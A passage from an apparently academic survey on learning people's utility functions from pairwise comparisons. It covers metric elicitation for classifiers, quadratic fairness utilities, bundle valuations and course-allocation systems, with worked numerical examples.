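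Further questions may expose the mistake. A coin flip for €160 is worth €64 to this person, so the learner estimates u(64) as 0.25 and predicts that they will be indifferent between €64 and a 25% chance of €400. If they weigh a 25% chance correctly, that gamble is worth €100 to them, and they choose it over €64, which contradicts the estimated curve.

But suppose they treat every probability p as p^1.32. A 25% chance then feels like 16%, the gamble is worth €64, and the prediction is right. As long as each gamble has only one prize above zero, this person answers exactly like an expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = x^0.76, so no number of such questions can distinguish the two. The learner can still be wrong about other lotteries, such as a coin flip between €400 and €100, which it predicts the person will value at €238. If the person counts the €100 as certain and treats the 50% chance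 of the other €300 as 40%, they value the flip at €220.

### Learning from noisy answers and clicks

Several methods allow for mistaken answers. According to Wei and colleagues, Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) allow a limited number of past answers to be wrong, so one contradiction doesn't empty the version space. Chen and Liu (2026) fit the curve that makes the observed choices most probable, given a model of response errors. They can also require the curve to be increasing, concave or limited in slope, since these are linear constraints.

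*IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) infers preferences from clicks instead of asking explicit questions. Its recommender system shows a list of products with uncertain results, such as investment funds, and records the order in which the user clicks on them. It assumes that users click on the most attractive product first. If someone sees five funds and clicks on the third and then the first, the system infers that they prefer the third to the first, and the first to the three they ignored. A list of n products gives n − 1 comparisons.

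After each list, the system looks for a new curve close to the previous one that agrees with the new comparisons. The curve may violate a comparison, but it incurs a penalty, so contradictory clicks do not stop the learning. In an experiment with several rates of response error, Wei and Liu found that the system did better than four alternatives, including one that ranks products by average return.

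The penalty for violating a comparison depends on how much the two products differ in utility under the previous curve. If their utilities are equal, the penalty is zero and the click has no effect on the new curve. The polyhedral methods choose such pairs because the answer cuts the version space near its centre. The penalty is highest for pairs with very different utilities, so a click that contradicts a clear prediction has the most influence. The weights therefore reduce the effect of confusing similar products, but not of accidentally clicking on a clearly worse one.

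The system draws the products for its lists at random, giving higher probabilities to those that the current curve rates highly, rather than choosing lists to learn as much as possible. A single parameter determines how often it shows the other products. A user who mostly sees safe funds gives the system little evidence about their utility for large losses, because such losses rarely appear among the possible results.

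## Quadratic utilities over a classifier's error rates

When money is the only attribute, the learner has to find a single curve, but with several attributes it may also have to find how they interact, as in the leave and bonus example. An early proved bound for learning such a utility comes from metric elicitation, which learns a person's utility over the error rates of classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "cancer" and "no cancer". A doctor may be sure that missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, but unable to say how much worse. The doctor instead compares pairs of classifiers by their error rates, and the learner works out the utility from the answers. Developers can then use this utility to choose or train classifiers.

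### The achievable error rates

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) starts with two classes. Two numbers describe a classifier: TP, the share of all patients who have cancer and are flagged, and TN, the share who are healthy and cleared. Because the share of patients with cancer is fixed, these two numbers determine the rates of missed cancers and false alarms.

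The learner may only ask the doctor to compare classifiers that could exist, which limits the possible pairs of TP and TN. Flagging everyone detects every cancer but clears nobody, and flagging no one does the reverse. Picking at random between two classifiers gives rates in between theirs, so the achievable set is convex. Reversing all of a classifier's predictions gives the point opposite it across the set's center, so a half-turn leaves the set unchanged. The set is shaped like a lens, with flagging everyone at one tip and flagging no one at the other.

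The upper edge of the lens consists of classifiers that flag every patient whose probability of cancer exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more cancers and clears fewer healthy people.

### Finding the best and worst points

Suppose the doctor's utility is 0.8 TP + 0.2 TN. For a patient whose probability of cancer is p, flagging adds 0.8p on average and clearing adds 0.2(1 − p), so the best threshold is p = 0.2. Each ratio of weights has a different best threshold, so the doctor's favourite classifier reveals the weights, as the favourite profile did in the transplant study.

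Along the upper edge, utility rises to the best point and then falls. The learner takes five points along the edge, asks the doctor to compare each with the next, and keeps the half that must contain the peak. With a tolerance of 0.02 radians in the direction of the weights, this takes seven halvings, or 28 comparisons. In simulations with error-free answers, the method recovered eight linear utilities to within 0.01. If the utility is known to be linear, one comparison is enough to halve the range, as in the flats example, but the four-comparison version works for any utility with a single peak along the edge.

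Many standard measures of classifiers are fractions with a linear numerator and denominator. The F1 score, for example, is 2TP/(TP + 1 − TN). Classifiers with the same F1 score lie on a straight line, and the lines for different scores all pass through one point outside the lens, where the numerator and denominator are both zero. The tangents to the lens at the best and worst classifiers are two of these lines. A second binary search, along the lower edge, finds the worst classifier, and the point where the two tangents cross then determines how the doctor ranks every pair. For a linear utility the lines are parallel, so finding the best classifier is enough.

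Comparisons don't determine the coefficients of such a fraction. For example, the F1 score equals 2J/(1 + J), where J = TP/(1 − TN) is the Jaccard coefficient. F1 increases with J, so the two measures have the same crossing point and rank all classifiers identically. In one simulation, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues used F1 as the true utility and told the learner that only TP appears in the numerator. The learner returned TP/(0.25TP − 0.75TN + 0.75), which has different coefficients but ranks every pair of classifiers as F1 does.

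Both searches need on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this order. If the doctor may answer wrongly whenever two utilities differ by less than ε_Ω, the error in linear weights can be as large as √2·ε + (2/k₀)√(2k₁ε_Ω), where k₀ and k₁ bound how densely patients' probabilities cluster around the best threshold. The square root appears because utility is nearly flat around its peak, as in the transplant study.

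### Why fairness leads to squares

A common fairness standard requires a classifier to detect the same share of true cases in every group. A linear utility can't represent this standard, because if it rewards raising group A's detection rate relative to group B's, it keeps doing so after A's rate has passed B's.

In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 crowdworkers to make twenty choices each between two imaginary hiring models, and fitted a linear utility over seven measures to each person's answers. One measure is the share of Black applicants the model recommends divided by the share of White applicants, where 1 means complete fairness. No weight on this ratio can make 1 the best value, because a positive weight makes 1.5 better than 1 and a negative weight makes 0.5 better than 1.

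A squared difference penalises gaps in both directions, and large gaps disproportionately. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, first posted in 2020, therefore consider utilities of the form

u(r) = a·r + ½ rᵀBr

where r contains k rates, such as the share of each class that the classifier labels correctly. The vector a has k entries. B is a symmetric table of k × k numbers, which describe the curvature in each rate and the interaction between each pair. Together they contain (k² + 3k)/2 different coefficients. According to Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, no earlier work had proved that a learner could recover a quadratic utility from pairwise comparisons.

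With two groups and several rates each, the learner fixes group B's classifier at random guessing and varies only group A's. The difference between the groups' rates is then A's distance from random guessing, so the fairness penalty becomes an ordinary quadratic in A's rates.

### From local slopes to coefficients

A quadratic is approximately linear over a short distance. Its gradient at a point z is a + Bz, and comparisons between options close to z reveal the gradient's direction but not its length.

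The method finds this direction at k + 2 points. The first is the centre, o, which has the rates of random guessing. Each of the next k points lies a fixed distance from the centre, with one rate raised, and the last point has the first rate lowered instead. Around each point, the learner searches a small sphere for the expert's favourite option, which lies in the direction of the slope. It does this by halving the range of one angle at a time.

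For an example with two rates, let r₁ and r₂ be the detection rates in groups A and B, with the same rate of false alarms in every option. Suppose the searches give these results:

| Detection rates in A and B | Value of one more point in B, relative to A |
|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1 |
| 60%, 50% | 3/2 |
| 50%, 60% | 2/3 |
| 40%, 50% | 2/3 |

The learner can set the value of a point in A at the centre to 1, since the scale is arbitrary. The first row then makes the slope at the centre (1, 1). Raising A's rate by 0.1 changes the slope by 0.1 times the first column of B, and lowering it does the opposite. The second and fourth rows therefore give

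- 1 + 0.1B₂₁ = 3/2 × (1 + 0.1B₁₁)
- 1 − 0.1B₂₁ = 2/3 × (1 − 0.1B₁₁)

Adding the two equations eliminates B₂₁ and gives B₁₁ = −2, and the first equation then gives B₂₁ = 2. B is symmetric, so B₁₂ is also 2. The third row gives 1 + 0.1B₂₂ = 2/3 × (1 + 0.1B₁₂), so B₂₂ = −2. Subtracting B times (0.5, 0.5) from the slope at the centre gives a = (1, 1). The utility is therefore r₁ + r₂ − (r₁ − r₂)², which means this person values detection equally in both groups and dislikes gaps between the two groups' detection rates.

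The paper's general formula for B leaves out the distance between the points, which is 0.1 here. Using the formula as printed would shrink the penalty for gaps to a tenth of its true size, so solving the equations directly is safer.

Small errors in the slopes can cause large errors in the coefficients. If the search at (60%, 50%) returned 1.45 instead of 1.5, an error of 3%, the same equations would give B₁₁ = −1.49 instead of −2, an error of 25%.

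If the true utility is linear, all four slopes are equal and the equations no longer determine B₁₁. No other formula could recover it from pairwise comparisons. For example, if s = r₁ + r₂, the utilities s and s − s²/10 have different values of B₁₁ but rank every pair in the same way, because the second rises whenever the first does. The paper assumes that the slope is nonzero at all k + 2 points, but this doesn't rule out linear utilities.

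### The upper and lower bounds

Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues scale a and B so that the squares of all their entries sum to 1. Let ϱ be the radius of the small spheres and ε the tolerance of the angle searches, and suppose again that the expert may be wrong only when two utilities differ by at most ε_Ω. Theorem 1 states that after O(k² log(1/ε)) comparisons, the errors are at most

- O(√k (ε + √(ϱ + ε_Ω/ϱ))) for a
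- O(k√k (ε + √(ϱ + ε_Ω/ϱ))) for B

By Theorem 2, a packing bound like those described earlier, any method needs Ω(k² log(1/(k√k ε))) comparisons to reach an error of k√k ε. Apart from constants, the two bounds differ only by the factor k√k inside the logarithm, so for a fixed number of rates they grow equally fast as ε falls.

However, the constants are far apart. The table uses ε = 0.01 and omits a constant from the packing count, so its minimums are approximate.

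| Rates | Free coefficients | Packing minimum | Method, worst case | Method, simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 21 | 576 | 265 |
| 3 | 8 | 34 | 1,080 | 669 |
| 4 | 13 | 47 | 1,728 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 19 | 60 | 2,520 | 1,880 |

Much of the excess is avoidable. With two rates, each point has only one angle to find, but the procedure repeats the search three times and uses up to three comparisons each time it halves the interval. Plain binary search would find the four slopes with about eight comparisons each, or 32 in all.

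The noise term is a more serious limitation, because further comparisons don't reduce it. Smaller spheres improve the linear approximation, but they bring the options closer together, so the expert makes more mistakes. The best compromise is ϱ = √ε_Ω, which leaves an error proportional to the fourth root of the noise. If the expert's answers are unreliable for differences below 0.01, the noise term is about 0.45. The bound for B multiplies that by k√k and an unspecified constant, although no coefficient can be larger than 1. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing at this level of noise. Halving the noise term requires an expert sixteen times as precise.

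### Simulations with random utilities

All the experiments with the quadratic method used simulated experts. For each number of rates from two to five, Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues drew 100 random quadratic utilities and tried to recover them. The errors were about a tenth of those from assuming that all coefficients are equal. The errors varied more with five rates because a few of the random utilities had a near-zero slope at one of the points, which makes the ratios unstable.

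A second experiment tested whether such errors matter in practice. On each of four real datasets, 80 classifiers were trained and ranked by a random quadratic utility (the true utility), then by the learned version of it. The two rankings were practically identical. Ranking by accuracy or by the linear part of the true utility matched the true utility's ranking less closely.

They also tested fairness utilities on two of the datasets, with groups defined by gender. The table shows agreement with the true ranking, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

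| Utility used for ranking | Adult (incomes) | Default (credit) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all errors and gaps | 0.376 | 0.495 |
| True linear part, no fairness penalty | 0.592 | 0.906 |
| Learned, with absolute differences | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Learned, with squared differences | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The third row comes from an older method that wrongly assumes the penalty is proportional to the size of the gap. It still ranks classifiers nearly as well as the correct model does, so for choosing among existing classifiers, including a penalty for gaps mattered more than getting the penalty's shape exactly right.

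The experiments are less informative about which coefficients a learner can omit. With k classes, where k is at least three, a full model has a separate rate for each kind of confusion, such as mistaking class 1 for class 3, and needs on the order of k⁴ comparisons. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues found that a model with only the k correct rates, one per class, ranked classifiers almost as well. But both datasets in this test have two classes, where each error rate is 1 minus a correct rate, so both models can represent the same utilities.

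### Comparing classifiers close to random guessing

The method needs a sphere of achievable rates around random guessing. One always exists if the data contain some information about every class, but it may be small. If the best balanced classifier is right 60% of the time in each of two classes, the achievable set extends only 0.14 from the centre towards better performance. The simulations assumed a radius of 0.2, which requires a classifier that is right about 64% of the time in each class. For fairness utilities, the sphere must be achievable in every group, and the learner needs a separate classifier for each group.

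All the questions therefore concern poor classifiers. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in both classes lies 0.57 from the centre, nearly three times as far as any option in the simulated questions. The learner has to extrapolate to the classifiers that people would use, which is safe only if the utility is quadratic over the whole range. The ranking experiment couldn't test that assumption, because its true utilities were quadratic by construction.

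Some people's views of fairness probably aren't quadratic. Suppose someone ignores gaps of up to 15 percentage points and objects strongly to larger ones. In the example above, all four slopes would be 1, so the learner would detect no concern about gaps. *EARN Fairness* (2024) asked 18 lay participants to choose a fairness measure and a threshold below which a difference counts as fair. Among those who chose measures that compare groups or subgroups, only two set the threshold at zero. Participants also disagreed about which kind of measure to use, and only two favoured comparing whole groups, as the squared penalties do.

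The small spheres also make the questions hard to answer. With ϱ = 0.01, two options differ by at most two percentage points in any rate, for instance 61% and 50% against 60% and 51%. An expert might need many repeats to answer such a question reliably. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues suggest that internet companies could deploy both classifiers to different groups of users and treat the users' reactions as the answer. Nobody would have to interpret percentages, but detecting such small differences would take very large trials.

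### Higher polynomials and simpler quadratics

The same approach extends to cubic utilities, which are approximately quadratic over a short distance. The learner runs the quadratic procedure around k shifted centres and an opposite point, then combines the results. A utility of degree d takes on the order of k^d comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the number of coefficients grows at the same rate. With five rates, the six runs would take more than 11,000 comparisons if each took the simulated average. Each run must also fit its small spheres inside another small sphere, which makes the options even harder to tell apart. The paper only sketches this extension and doesn't bound its error.

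Extra assumptions can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed in the quadratic case. If the rates don't interact, B is diagonal, and the number of comparisons grows in proportion to k instead of k². Classes whose errors are about equally harmful can share coefficients. Without such assumptions, a problem with 1,000 classes has about 500,000 coefficients.

Sometimes the learner doesn't need the coefficients. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, uses local slopes to train a classifier when the formula for its utility is unknown. Each training step needs only the slope at the current error rates, so the learner asks about the classifiers that training reaches. In this version, a computer returns each classifier's numerical value. Hiranandani discusses a possible extension in which a person compares pairs of classifiers instead.

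### Tests with people and later work

The first test with people covered only linear utilities. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people to compare cancer classifiers, using flow charts and bar charts of the results for 100 patients. They estimated the weight each person put on detected cancers by halving the range of possible weights five times, with up to four comparisons per halving. The weights ranged from 0.64 to 0.97. The learned utilities predicted 91% of the answers to fifteen random comparisons per person, ranging from 73% to 100% for individuals.

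Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline for these scores. Because detected cancers carried so much weight, the rule "choose the classifier that misses fewer cancers" might also have predicted most of the answers. None of the participants reported more than some knowledge of healthcare, so the study provides little evidence about doctors. It does support asking for comparisons, since participants found comparing two classifiers easier than naming a number. Everyone knew which error was worse, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse.

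The quadratic method doesn't seem to have had a similar test, and much of the later work uses utilities that are linear in the unknown weights. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds attributes such as price and response time to the error rates. With two classes and two such attributes, its method recovered simulated linear utilities from 120 comparisons. The method finds each weight separately, so it can't detect whether a fast response matters more when the classifier is accurate.

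Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, fix the curved part of the utility in advance and learn one number, θ. Their classifiers may name several classes when unsure, and θ, which lies between 1 and 3, measures the user's tolerance for such vague answers. A correct answer naming n classes is worth (θ + (1 − θ)/n)/n, so one naming two classes is worth between 0.5 and 1. The first question might compare a classifier that names the single right class 80% of the time with one that does so 65% of the time and gives a correct pair another 20% of the time. The two are equally good at θ = 2, so either answer halves the range of possible values for θ.

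Pooling several people's answers can also reduce the number of questions each person must answer. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) applies this to the ideal-point model, with a quadratic utility over items instead of error rates. The learner doesn't know in advance how much a difference in each direction counts towards an item's distance from the ideal. It uses different users' answers to learn the distance measure on smaller subspaces, then combines the results.

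## Valuations of bundles of goods

A quadratic utility over error rates has two nonlinear parts, the curvature in each rate and the interactions between rates. A utility over bundles of goods has only interactions, because each item's attribute is 1 if the item is in the bundle and 0 if not, and squaring it doesn't change its value. But any number of items can interact, so without further assumptions, the value of each bundle could be unrelated to the values of the others.

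### Substitutes and complements

A valuation f assigns a value f(S) to each bundle S and 0 to the empty bundle. Economists sort valuations into classes by how the items interact. In the following four classes, an extra item never lowers the value, and each class contains the ones before it.

- Additive: a bundle is worth the sum of its items. If bread is worth €2 and jam €3, together they are worth €5.
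- Submodular: an item never adds more to a bundle than to a smaller part of that bundle. A first umbrella might be worth €10, a second €3 and a third €1.
- XOS, or fractionally subadditive: the value is the largest of several additive valuations. Suppose someone can spend the weekend either camping, where a tent and a stove are worth €40 each, or at home, where a guitar is worth €50. The stove adds nothing to the guitar alone, but it raises the value of guitar and tent from €50 to €80, so this valuation isn't submodular.
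- Subadditive: splitting a bundle in two never lowers the total value. Suppose any one or two volumes of a three-volume work are worth €10, and all three €20. This isn't XOS, because an additive valuation that gives all three volumes €20 gives some pair at least €13.

Strong complements fall outside all four classes. A left shoe and a right shoe may be worth nothing separately and €50 together.

### Learning with reference bundles

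Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, show how to learn such valuations approximately. They use an older result that for every submodular valuation f of n items, there are item weights such that the square root of any bundle S's total weight lies between f(S) and √n · f(S). So when one bundle is worth more than √n times as much as another, comparing their total weights orders them correctly, even if the valuation isn't additive.

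The learner can't simply fit one weighted sum to all the answers, because pairs with closer values may contradict it, and a comparison doesn't reveal how close two values are. The method uses reference bundles instead:

1. Draw bundles at random from the distribution on which the predictions will be tested. Set some aside as reference bundles and sort them by asking for comparisons.
2. Find the place of every other sampled bundle among the references by binary search.
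3. For each pair of references, look for item weights and a threshold that separate the sampled bundles below the lower reference from those above the higher one.
4. Keep the pairs for which such a separator exists, but drop any pair that encloses another kept pair.
5. To compare two new bundles, look for a separator that puts one below its threshold and the other above.

If two references differ by more than a factor of √n, the separator in step 3 must exist. We don't know which references are that far apart, so the learner tries all pairs. Step 4 is necessary because the learner fits each separator without the bundles between its two references, so the separator can be wrong on those bundles.

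In this method, the learner chooses the comparisons but not the bundles. Choosing the comparisons saves many questions, since binary search places a bundle among 106 references with 7 comparisons instead of 106. But if the random sample contains no informative bundle, the learner can't construct one.

### What the separation factor means

Balcan and colleagues call a class learnable "with separation α" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner wrongly predicts at most a fraction ε of random pairs, counting only errors on pairs whose values differ by at least a factor of α. The learner could get all closer pairs wrong and still meet this definition. For submodular valuations of 100 items, α is 10, so there is no guarantee for a choice between a bundle worth €20 and one worth €150.

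We can't tell from the answers which pairs the guarantee covers, either, because squaring a valuation changes none of the answers but turns a factor of 10 between two bundles' values into a factor of 100.

The main results are as follows, without logarithmic factors in the sample sizes:

| Valuations | Separation | Sampled bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | about √n | n/ε³ |
| XOS | about √n | n/ε³ |
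| Submodular | √n | n/ε³ |
| Submodular with curvature κ | √n or 1/(1 − κ), whichever is smaller | n/ε³ |
| Coverage | 1 + ε | n³/ε⁵ |
| Interactions among at most k items | 1 | n^k/ε² |

The curvature κ measures how far a submodular valuation is from an additive one. If every item adds at least half of its stand-alone value for a person who already has all the others, κ is at most ½ and the separation falls to 2. In a coverage valuation, each item covers part of a larger set, as a television package covers programmes, and a bundle is worth the total weight of everything it covers.

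For submodular valuations, Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner with a polynomial number of random bundles can achieve a separation much below the cube root of n. The proof constructs a collection of bundles to which a submodular valuation can assign any combination of high values, n^(1/3), and low values, of order log n. Comparisons among the bundles in the sample therefore give no information about the others. But with the constants in the proof, the high value exceeds the low one only when there are millions of items, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better separation for a hundred items. For XOS valuations, a similar argument gives a lower bound of order √n/log n, close to what the method achieves.

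The sample sizes are also too large for small problems. For 20 items, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula in the proof requires about 26 million bundles if its unspecified constant is 1, which is 25 times the number of possible bundles. The result is more useful for showing how the sample size grows with the number of items. With 50 items, the sample rises to only about 66 million, while the number of possible bundles rises to about 10¹⁵.

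A second version of the method covers pairs whose values differ by at least a fixed amount β, rather than by a factor. It applies to submodular and XOS valuations between 0 and 1, with bundles drawn uniformly, and approximates the valuation by a polynomial. For submodular valuations with β = ε = 0.1, the formula gives the polynomial a degree of about 190,000. With fewer items than that, the polynomial has a separate coefficient for every bundle, so the approximation doesn't reduce how many numbers must be learned.

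### Interactions among a few items

The separation disappears if only small groups of items interact. To describe such a valuation, Balcan and colleagues assign a number g(T) to each group T of at most k items. A bundle's value is the sum of g(T) over all groups that have at least one item in the bundle.

Suppose a laptop alone is worth €500, a tablet alone €300 and both together €600. The overlap of €200 is g of the pair. The laptop's own number is €300 and the tablet's is €100, so both together are worth 300 + 100 + 200 = €600. For complements, the number for the pair is negative. In the earlier example, each shoe's own number is +50 and the pair's is −50, so one shoe is worth 50 − 50 = 0 and two are worth 50 + 50 − 50 = 50.

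Each feature therefore records whether a bundle contains any item from a particular group, and the valuation is a weighted sum of these features, as with the polynomial features described earlier. With 20 items and groups of at most two, there are 210 features, as counted earlier, and 1,048,576 possible bundles. The weighted sum now equals f instead of approximating it to within a factor of √n, so it orders every pair of bundles correctly, however close their values. The learner then needs separators only for neighbouring references, so the sample size grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³.

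The reference bundles are unnecessary for this class because the passive bound of Ge and colleagues, which is of order n^k/ε, applies directly to the 210 features. If the constants are 1 for both methods, then with ε = 0.1 the passive method needs about 2,100 random pairs, while the method with references needs about 1.6 million sampled bundles. The references are useful only when no short list of features describes the valuation exactly.

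The limit on interactions can be wrong. Suppose a student values three demanding courses at 1, 2 and 3 and can manage any two, but taking all three is so much work that it lowers their total value by 10. In a model with only pairwise interactions, the value of all three courses equals the sum of the three pairs' values minus the sum of the three single courses' values. This number is positive because the student prefers every pair to either of its courses alone, so the model predicts that the student would rather take all three courses than none. The true value is −4. If the learner asks about all three courses, it finds that no weights fit the answers, but the model fits every comparison between smaller bundles, so a learner that only asks about those won't detect the error.

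Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions*, avoid fixing k by learning which groups of items interact. Their model adds a bonus or penalty for each group that a bundle contains completely. In a similar example with four items, five numbers describe the preferences, whereas a model with all interactions among up to three items needs 14. The method looks for the simplest models that fit the answers and makes a prediction only if all of them agree. It learns passively from a fixed set of comparisons, and the evidence for its accuracy is experimental. Gilbert and colleagues cite an earlier method by Bigot and colleagues that provably learns generalised additive utilities in polynomial time when there is a fixed limit on the size of the groups.

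The same approach works for scores instead of items. *RIGA* (2023) describes the 2-additive Choquet integral, in which the feature for a pair is the smaller of its two scores. For n scores, there are again (n² + n)/2 weights.

### Bundles that the learner composes

In an appendix, Balcan and colleagues consider submodular valuations whose values are whole numbers from 0 to k, and let the learner construct the bundles it compares. If the only values are 0 and 1, a bundle is worth 1 exactly when it contains at least one item from some unknown set. The learner can identify that set by comparing each item with the empty bundle, which takes 20 comparisons for 20 items.

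For larger k, every bundle contains a smaller bundle of at most k items that is worth as much as the whole. It can be built by starting with no items and adding only those that raise the value. Each addition raises the value by at least 1, so there are at most k additions. The learner can therefore sort all bundles of up to k items and value any larger bundle by the best small one inside it. This takes on the order of n^k comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, and predicts every pair correctly without requiring any separation between the two values.

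With 20 items and k = 10, there are 616,666 bundles of at most 10 items to sort. The learner can sort far fewer if it only has to be right when two values differ by more than a factor of 5. The ten valuable items can be split into five pairs, and the best pair is worth at least a fifth of the whole, so it is enough to sort the 211 bundles of at most two items. This takes about a thousand comparisons. A learner with random bundles has a similar separation of 4.5 for 20 items, but its bound is in the millions of bundles and still allows some errors. The composed method needs few questions because it assumes that the valuation has few levels.

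### Finding a good bundle without learning the valuation

A learner that only has to find one good bundle needs even fewer comparisons. It starts with an empty bundle and repeatedly adds the item the person would most like to add, which it finds by asking them to compare two items at a time. For submodular valuations, this greedy procedure finds a bundle worth at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best one of the same size. In the earlier example of flats with ten out of twenty extras, it takes 19 + 18 + … + 10 = 145 comparisons if the answers are error-free, whereas finding the best flat under an arbitrary monotone utility takes 184,755.

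*Noisy Submodular Maximization via Adaptive Sampling* (Singla, Tschiatschek and Krause, 2015) extends the procedure to noisy answers. Near-ties require many repeated comparisons, so the method looks for a group of top items with a clear gap between it and the rest, and adds a random member of that group. With high probability, the expected value of the final bundle is at least 63% of the best possible, minus a chosen tolerance. The number of comparisons depends on the size of the gaps. In a test with crowdworkers, the method used their comparisons to select six photographs that summarise a collection of pictures of Venice.

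To learn the whole function, one can use a neural network with submodularity built in. Bhatt, Das and Bilmes (2024), in *Deep Submodular Peripteral Networks*, give each item several non-negative scores, pool the scores over the bundle, and pass the totals through increasing curves that flatten out. They train the network on graded comparisons, which record which of two bundles is better and by how much. In experiments, it learned more effectively than general-purpose networks for sets, which can lose submodularity during training. The grades came from a known function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate, so the results are little evidence of how well people could supply them. The paper gives no bound on the number of comparisons needed.

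### Course schedules

Wharton and Columbia's business schools assign courses with a system called Course Match. Students can rate each course and enter a bonus or penalty for any pair, so 25 courses allow 25 ratings and 300 adjustments. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in a lab experiment rated only half of the courses and entered 1.08 adjustments on average. Either their preferences were nearly additive or they found interactions hard to state.

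Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues therefore add comparisons. They train a neural network on the student's ratings and use it to choose the schedule with the highest predicted utility among those the student could get. The student compares this schedule with others from a sorted list until binary search finds its place, and the researchers then train the network on the new order. After 25 answers, the list contains at least ten schedules, which gives the order of at least 45 pairs. A proposition gives the number of pairs that can be inferred this way, but nobody has proved how well the network predicts the utility of other schedules.

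They tested the method on 100 simulated students who made realistic mistakes in their ratings but none in their comparisons. The table shows the average utility of the schedules that students received, as a percentage of what the system achieves with full knowledge of their preferences. In the middle column, the student always compares the new schedule with the best one so far.

| Comparisons | Sorted list | Best so far | Random pairs |
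|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 86.7% | 79.9% |
| 20 | 90.2% | 88.8% | 80.9% |

Most of the gain comes from asking about schedules that are both attractive and available. The sorted list adds little to average utility but helps the worst-off student more, raising that student's utility after ten comparisons from 46.3% to 52.2%.

The simulation is weaker evidence about nonlinear utilities because the comparisons mainly corrected mistakes in the ratings. Without those mistakes, the original system reached 98.8%, so ratings and pairwise adjustments could already express nearly everything these students wanted.

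A language model can also answer the comparisons on a student's behalf. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the student describes their preferences once in ordinary text, including which courses complement or duplicate each other, and the model answers from that description. In simulations without limits on course places, this raised the value of the student's schedule by 19.3%, compared with 14.2% when the student answered 20 comparisons. However, another language model wrote the descriptions from the simulated students' exact utilities. Real students might leave out the same interactions that they failed to enter in Course Match.

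### Configurations, routes and explanations

Many combinatorial problems, such as choosing a delivery route, have too many solutions to list. The strongest guarantees here are for additive utilities, including the bound of about n² comparisons from Cohen-Addad and colleagues described earlier. They also prove that on the order of nB log(nB) comparisons are enough to sort all the bundles if the item weights are whole numbers between −B and B. Ties make this possible, because when two bundles tie, swapping the items in which they differ never changes a bundle's value, so the learner can infer the values of other bundles without asking about them. Cohen-Addad and colleagues leave submodular, XOS and subadditive objectives as an open question.

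Practical methods usually assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as a route's duration and fuel consumption. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, prepare a pool of solutions in advance so that people don't have to wait while a solver constructs each question. The method fits several weight vectors to the answers and favours solutions with high average utility or on which the vectors disagree. It takes the two options from different clusters of the pool so that they aren't too similar. In experiments on computer configurations and routes, it needed fewer questions than earlier methods, but it has no proved bound.

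Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, learn which explanations of a Sudoku step people find easiest to follow. They noticed that an earlier method often paired an explanation with one that was no better on any feature, so the answer was obvious. Their method requires each option to be better than the other on at least one feature. It produced better explanations than the standard approach with both simulated and real users. This paper also gives no bound on the number of questions.

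Foschini and colleagues also explain that this field keeps to linear utilities because many solvers can't optimise nonlinear ones, even when the answers would let a learner estimate them. The course allocation method avoids this problem by using a type of neural network that can be rewritten as a mixed-integer program, which standard solvers accept.

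## Preferences whose weights depend on other features or on circumstances

The value of an item can depend on the rest of its bundle, and the weight on any other attribute can vary too. It can depend on three things:

- Another attribute of the same option. In the leave and bonus example, a month of leave was worth more to someone with a larger bonus.
- The circumstances, which both options share. A robot's distance from a stove matters more when the stove is hot.
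- The pair of options shown. Someone comparing two flats may look only at the attribute on which they differ most.

If attributes interact, one utility function still ranks every outcome, although it isn't a weighted sum of the attributes. If the weights depend on the circumstances, each set of circumstances has its own utility function. But if they depend on the pair shown, there may be no utility function at all. Suppose someone scores three flats out of 10:

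| Flat | Price | Location | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 9 |

A and B differ most in price, so the person picks A. B and C differ most in location, so they pick B. C and A differ most in size, so they pick C. No utility function can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Adding features to the model can't fix this, although it did fix the missing product in the leave and bonus example.

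### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, describes preferences for one attribute that can reverse with the value of another. Suppose someone always prefers a flat with parking. With parking, they would rather live in a suburb, but without it they would rather live in the centre. The CP-net has an arrow from parking to location and lists which location they prefer in each case, all else being equal. From best to worst, the four kinds of flat are:

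1. parking, suburb
2. parking, centre
3. no parking, centre
4. no parking, suburb

The utility 3p − s + 2ps gives the same order, where p is 1 with parking and s is 1 in a suburb. The weight on s is 2p − 1, so it is +1 with parking and −1 without. A CP-net records only the sign of such a weight, so the leave and bonus example would have no arrow, because more leave is better whatever the bonus.

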